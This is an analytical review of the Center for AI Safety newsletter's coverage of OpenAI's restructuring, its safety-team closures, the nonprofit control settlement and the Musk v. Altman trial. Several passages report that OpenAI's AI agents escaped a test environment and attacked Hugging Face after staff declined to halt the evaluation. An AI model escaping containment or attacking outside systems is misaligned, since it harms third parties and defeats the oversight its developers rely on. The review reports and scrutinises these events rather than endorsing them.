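A reader disputed the section point by point in the comments on the Center for AI Safety's page. The reader argued that Clark had supported other regulations in the same essay, and that a company can belong to TechNet without sharing all of its positions. The reader also said that the only source for the testing claim contained several inaccuracies, and that the institute had since published evaluations of several leading models. The reader added that Anthropic had just released alignment research that safety researchers praised, and that the writer who had raised doubts about the trust had since published reassuring new information.

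The objection about testing is the most serious because it challenges a factual claim, and the newsletter should have checked it. But the reader's evidence, mainly social media posts, is not conclusive. An institute did evaluate some models, but that does not show it saw Claude 3 before release. The points about Clark and TechNet add context but don't prove the newsletter wrong. Good new research has no bearing on whether Anthropic oversold an earlier paper. The online text has no correction or reply.

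The section also attributed its complaints unevenly. It attributed those about OpenAI to named people or an open letter, but two of those about Anthropic to "some" who argue or worry. Putting the companies side by side suited CAIS's view that no AI company can regulate itself, but the evidence was stronger against OpenAI, which had admitted to the contracts and promised to change them, than against Anthropic, where the case rested partly on inference.

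CAIS also had a direct interest in one of the complaints, because its lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047. The newsletter disclosed this in issue 40, two months after it had criticised Anthropic for joining a group that opposed the bill. In November, a reader raised a similar problem with a story in *The Trump Circle on AI Safety*, which presented Elon Musk as the most prominent AI safety advocate close to Donald Trump without disclosing that the director of CAIS advised Musk's company.

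### Two more closures in 2026

OpenAI later closed other teams with similar purposes. In September 2024, on the day Murati announced that she was leaving, Altman announced a mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam to promote the company's mission. Issue 42, published six days later, covered her resignation but not the new team. OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026, moved its seven employees to other groups and made Achiam "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. It is unclear whether the newsletter reported this. A link item would have been enough, because the team was far smaller than Superalignment and OpenAI had made no comparable public promise about it.

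The Preparedness team mattered more, because it monitored catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. OpenAI dissolved it in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

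Issue 79 of the newsletter covered that attack at length. It also reported that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be the first to reach the "critical" level for cyberattack capabilities under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for classifying dangerous models and deciding whether to release them. The story did not mention that OpenAI had closed the team responsible for monitoring such dangers, though the closure may have come too late for that issue. Issue 80, which covered late August, included another long story on the attack and a link item on OpenAI's latest safety improvements, but it did not report the closure either.

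## How did it report the fight over nonprofit control of OpenAI?

The newsletter's best coverage of the fight over OpenAI's structure was two stories from the spring of 2025, in issues 53 and 54. Both explained what the public could lose if the nonprofit no longer controlled OpenAI's business. But when two state attorneys general settled the matter that October, the newsletter reported the outcome in one sentence, which mentioned neither the attorneys general nor the nonprofit.

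### The first plan and Musk's bid

In September 2024, news broke that OpenAI wanted to end the nonprofit's control of its business. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) covered this in issue 42 of its newsletter, in two short paragraphs at the end of a story about OpenAI's new model, o1. OpenAI expected to raise over $6.5 billion, at a valuation that could reach $150 billion. Its talks with investors reportedly included removing the cap on their returns, and the company was "reportedly planning" to leave the nonprofit board's control. A link item in the same issue left out "reportedly" and stated that OpenAI "is set to remove nonprofit control". The issue also summarised a chapter of CAIS's textbook that advises AI companies to consider capped-profit structures, but did not point out that OpenAI had such a structure and was about to give it up.

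The newsletter gave less attention to OpenAI's formal plan of December 2024. Neither the next issue, *The Transition* (23 January 2025), nor the stories in issue 47 mentioned it.

In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. O'Brien (2025) reported in *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion* that the bidders included Musk's company xAI and several investment firms. Musk's lawyer said the group wanted to turn OpenAI back into a charitable research lab. Altman refused the same day and jokingly offered to buy Twitter for a tenth of Musk's bid.

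Issue 48, the Center for AI Safety's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, was the first after Musk's bid, but it covered only two research papers and had no list of links. Issue 49, the Center for AI Safety's *Superintelligence Strategy*, included the bid as a link item on 6 March but gave the price as "$97.4", without the word "billion". The item usefully explained that the offer would probably make OpenAI's conversion harder by raising the value of the nonprofit's stake. A charity that gives up an asset should get a fair price for it, and directors who let control go for much less than $97.4 billion would have to explain why. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk’s $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI could cause problems*, also expected trouble for Altman. The item added that a judge had refused Musk a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the conversion before trial, but was open to an early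 trial.

The item named only Musk as the bidder for control of OpenAI. It did not tell readers that xAI was also part of the bid, or that Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, was still advising xAI.

### The open letter and its six safeguards

The Center for AI Safety's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, issue 53 of the newsletter, published on 29 April 2025, led with an open letter from former OpenAI employees and outside experts. They asked the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, to stop the restructuring. These officials supervise charities on the public's behalf. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

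The newsletter listed six safeguards that the letter's authors thought OpenAI would weaken or lose:

- The nonprofit's mission takes precedence over any duty to make a profit, whereas a PBC would have to balance the two.
- The nonprofit's directors have a fiduciary duty to the charitable purpose, which the attorneys general can enforce.
- Investors' returns above the cap go to the nonprofit.
- Most of the nonprofit's directors must be independent, with limits on their financial stakes and on voting where they have a conflict of interest.
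- The nonprofit, and not the investors, governs artificial general intelligence (AGI) once OpenAI has built it.
- OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, promises that it will stop competing with another safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and help it instead.

The newsletter did not explain the profit cap in numbers. At the original limit of 100 times, an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake grew to $5 billion, the other $4 billion would go to the nonprofit. But issue 27, *Defensive Accelerationism*, described 20% annual increases in the cap. If those increases compound, the cap would reach about 619 times after ten years, and the investor could keep the whole $5 billion. After twenty years, the investor's limit would be about $38 billion. Issue 53 made the cap look stronger than it was by not mentioning the annual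 increase.

Most of the story attributes its claims to the letter or its authors. The main exception is the newsletter's own assertion that the restructuring "would dismantle the governance safeguards OpenAI originally championed". The list that follows is more careful, reporting that OpenAI "may" eliminate the cap, that nobody knows whether the commitment to an independent board would survive, and that the future of the promise to help a competitor is "unclear". The newsletter's assertion was better supported on the question of control, since the Delaware Department of Justice later confirmed that OpenAI's first proposal would have stopped the nonprofit from overseeing the business.

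The April story contains no reply from OpenAI. Two weeks later, OpenAI (2025) sent California's attorney general a letter answering a petition against its plans. It said it was "fully compliant with its legal obligations" and that many of the petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". The letter came too late to quote, but the story could have mentioned OpenAI's need for capital, which the newsletter's issue 42 had given as the likely reason for the change.

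### The revised plan

On 5 May 2025, six days after issue 53, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, though the business would still become a public benefit corporation. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Eight days after the announcement, *OpenAI Updates Restructure Plan* (issue 54) called the plan "light on specifics" and gave two reasons to doubt that it would preserve the safeguards.

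First, the new company would issue ordinary stock with no cap on returns, so if OpenAI developed AGI, the nonprofit would control only part of the resulting wealth.

Their second doubt was about the nonprofit's power. The nonprofit would own shares and choose the company's directors, but those directors would have to balance the mission against investors' returns. The nonprofit would also lose its direct oversight of how OpenAI developed and released its models. On this reading, it could not stop a dangerous release, only replace the directors who approved it.

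The newsletter gave OpenAI's case for the change one sentence, in which Altman described it as a simplification that would help the company raise capital. It did report strong evidence for this, since up to $30 billion in funding led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the plan. OpenAI also argued that the change would benefit the nonprofit. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote that the nonprofit would now have "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and that its stake would grow with the company. He announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and protection against AI's risks. Taylor's argument is reasonable, because under the cap the nonprofit had to wait for the excess until investors had made enormous profits.

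The story also wrongly states that the December 2024 plan "prompted a lawsuit" from Musk, who had already filed the suit in August 2024. The writers may have been thinking of his later request for an injunction against the conversion.

### The final terms of October 2025

The newsletter's doubt about money proved correct. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now own the same type of ordinary stock, with no cap on returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

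The foundation also has a warrant, a right to additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 16.6% a year. The warrant partly replaces the cap, since it gives the foundation more shares the further the price exceeds the target, but OpenAI's page describes these only as "significant additional equity" without giving an amount. The nonprofit's portion of the profits would have approached 100% as OpenAI grew under a fixed cap, but it now starts at about a quarter and can rise only as far as the warrant allows. The nonprofit probably does better than before if OpenAI becomes a very successful company, and worse in the extreme case for which the cap existed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, regrets the loss of the cap but accepts that a stake now worth close to $200 billion lets the foundation start spending sooner.

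The second doubt holds up less well, because the attorneys general obtained conditions that the May announcement had not contained. The memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI gives the nonprofit a special class of shares, Class N, with the sole power to appoint and remove the company's directors, so its control does not depend on its 26% stake. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The balancing behind the newsletter's doubt therefore applies only to the rest of the business.

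The nonprofit also kept direct oversight of releases through its Safety and Security Committee. The committee has "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, and it can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The newsletter had expected the nonprofit to lose this kind of power.

Even so, the nonprofit's control has several weaknesses:

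- Only the power to appoint directors is exclusive. Not For Private Gain noted that the nonprofit has a "non-exclusive right to fire" them, which leaves room for someone else to remove directors it wants to keep.
- The nonprofit's board may give up the Class N shares if it chooses. California gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, but the memorandum gives the state no veto.
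- Seven of the foundation's eight directors also joined the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was the only exception, so the people supervising the company were largely supervising themselves.

Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when the news organisation CalMatters asked how it would protect the foundation's independence.

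The terms also only partly preserve the other safeguards in the open letter. The company must publish the Charter, which still includes the promise to help a competitor that is close to AGI. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but its board decides who qualifies. The nonprofit gets access to the company's research and models, but the memorandum does not reserve AGI for the nonprofit.

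Issue 65 included none of this. Its only coverage of the settlement was a link item reporting that OpenAI had announced a restructuring into a PBC and "some new terms in their relationship with Microsoft". A reader who remembered issue 54 would still have thought that the nonprofit was about to lose its say over releases. The omission was unfair to OpenAI. It also meant that the Center for AI Safety missed a good example of the public authority over AI companies that its newsletter had been calling for, since two state officials had just made OpenAI accept binding safety conditions.

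### Control since the settlement

Kolter testified at the Musk v. Altman trial on 12 May 2026 that the safety committee had formally requested two delays to model releases and had caused others by asking for more information. He also said nobody had resisted, according to Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review of the settlement. His testimony is the best evidence so far against the newsletter's second doubt, although OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed or why.

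The same review found reasons for concern. The committee consists of part-time directors, and there was no public sign that it had its own staff. OpenAI had until late October to have a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, but it had not done so by September. It had instead added two people to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Taylor told the court that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have been describing the nonprofit's legal role, but his answer fits poorly with the settlement.

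The attack on Hugging Face in July was a harder test. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a safety evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". It is unclear whether the committee knew about this or about earlier failures. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. That rating goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because bad judgement about a risk does not show that anyone put profit first. But the incident raises the question of what the committee can prevent if nobody tells it about a problem in time.

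OpenAI is also reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Under California's terms, the company needs the nonprofit's written approval before it issues most new kinds of stock that carry a vote on directors, so it could go public without weakening the nonprofit's control. But the nonprofit's board, which would give that approval, largely overlaps with the company's. The campaigners want OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights would still apply after the sale. None of the headlines of the newsletter's issues 75 to 86, from June to November 2026, concerns OpenAI's structure.

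### Musk v. Altman

Issue 73, *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*, covered the trial, which opened in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026. Musk claimed that he had donated $38 million to a nonprofit for the safe development of AI, and that Altman and Greg Brockman had betrayed this purpose by turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, now worth over $850 billion. The newsletter attributed the claim to Musk but did not mention that the nonprofit still legally controlled the business. Issue 65 had not mentioned this either, so a reader who relied on the two issues could easily have thought the nonprofit had lost control.

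The story focuses most on the founders' early power struggle. It quotes a January 2018 email in which Brockman told his co-founders that "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity", and contrasts it with his private diary, where he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the nonprofit" from Musk by converting it without him, and called that "pretty morally bankrupt". The diary is good evidence that Brockman thought about getting rich and saw a moral problem with excluding Musk, but weaker evidence that he broke a promise, because people write down temptations they don't act on. The newsletter did not include Brockman's explanation of the entries.

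The newsletter also included Altman's side. He denied ever promising Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and testified that Musk had wanted "total control" of any for-profit company and had speculated about passing it on to his children. Musk had tried to make OpenAI part of Tesla and had offered Altman a seat on its board. This testimony weakened Musk's image as a defender of the charity by suggesting that he had tried to own OpenAI himself and failed.

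The story used the diary as evidence of the founders' motives in 2018 but left out Kolter's testimony about delayed releases, which dealt with how the nonprofit's powers worked in 2026. The testimony was more relevant than the diary to a concern the newsletter had raised a year earlier, about whether the nonprofit could control the company's behaviour.

The newsletter did not object when the judge barred talk of extinction, although CAIS is best known for its statement on that risk. When Musk told the jury that AI could kill everyone, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers interrupted him and called a break. With the jury out of the room, she told him and his lawyers "not to talk about extinction again". The story does not explain why, but its earlier remark that the legal questions were narrow suggests a reason. The risk of extinction had little to do with whether Altman and Brockman had broken an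 agreement, and talk of it could easily have swayed the jury.

On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The newsletter reported this correctly, but its statement that the jury decided "to dismiss the case" was imprecise, since a jury makes findings and the judge enters the judgment. It also relayed Musk's complaint that he had lost on a "technicality" without giving the other side. Time limits protect people from having to defend themselves over old events after memories have faded, and OpenAI had set up its for-profit company in 2019, five years before Musk sued.

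The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether the founders had betrayed the charity. Musk has said he intends to appeal, and the underlying dispute could be revived if he persuades a higher court that he sued in time. The verdict does not change the October 2025 settlement, and the memorandum from the California Department of Justice states that it does not determine anyone's rights in other litigation.

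Issue 73 does not disclose Hendrycks's connection to xAI. The omission does not seem to have affected the story, which put Musk's defeat in the headline and included unflattering testimony about him. It also reported his admission that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, meaning it had trained its own model on their outputs. An editor trying to protect xAI would probably have left that out. Still, readers needed to know about the connection to judge the coverage, because the story was about a lawsuit by xAI's founder against its competitor. The lack of disclosure was more serious in issue 49, because xAI was one of the bidders and the item did not name it.
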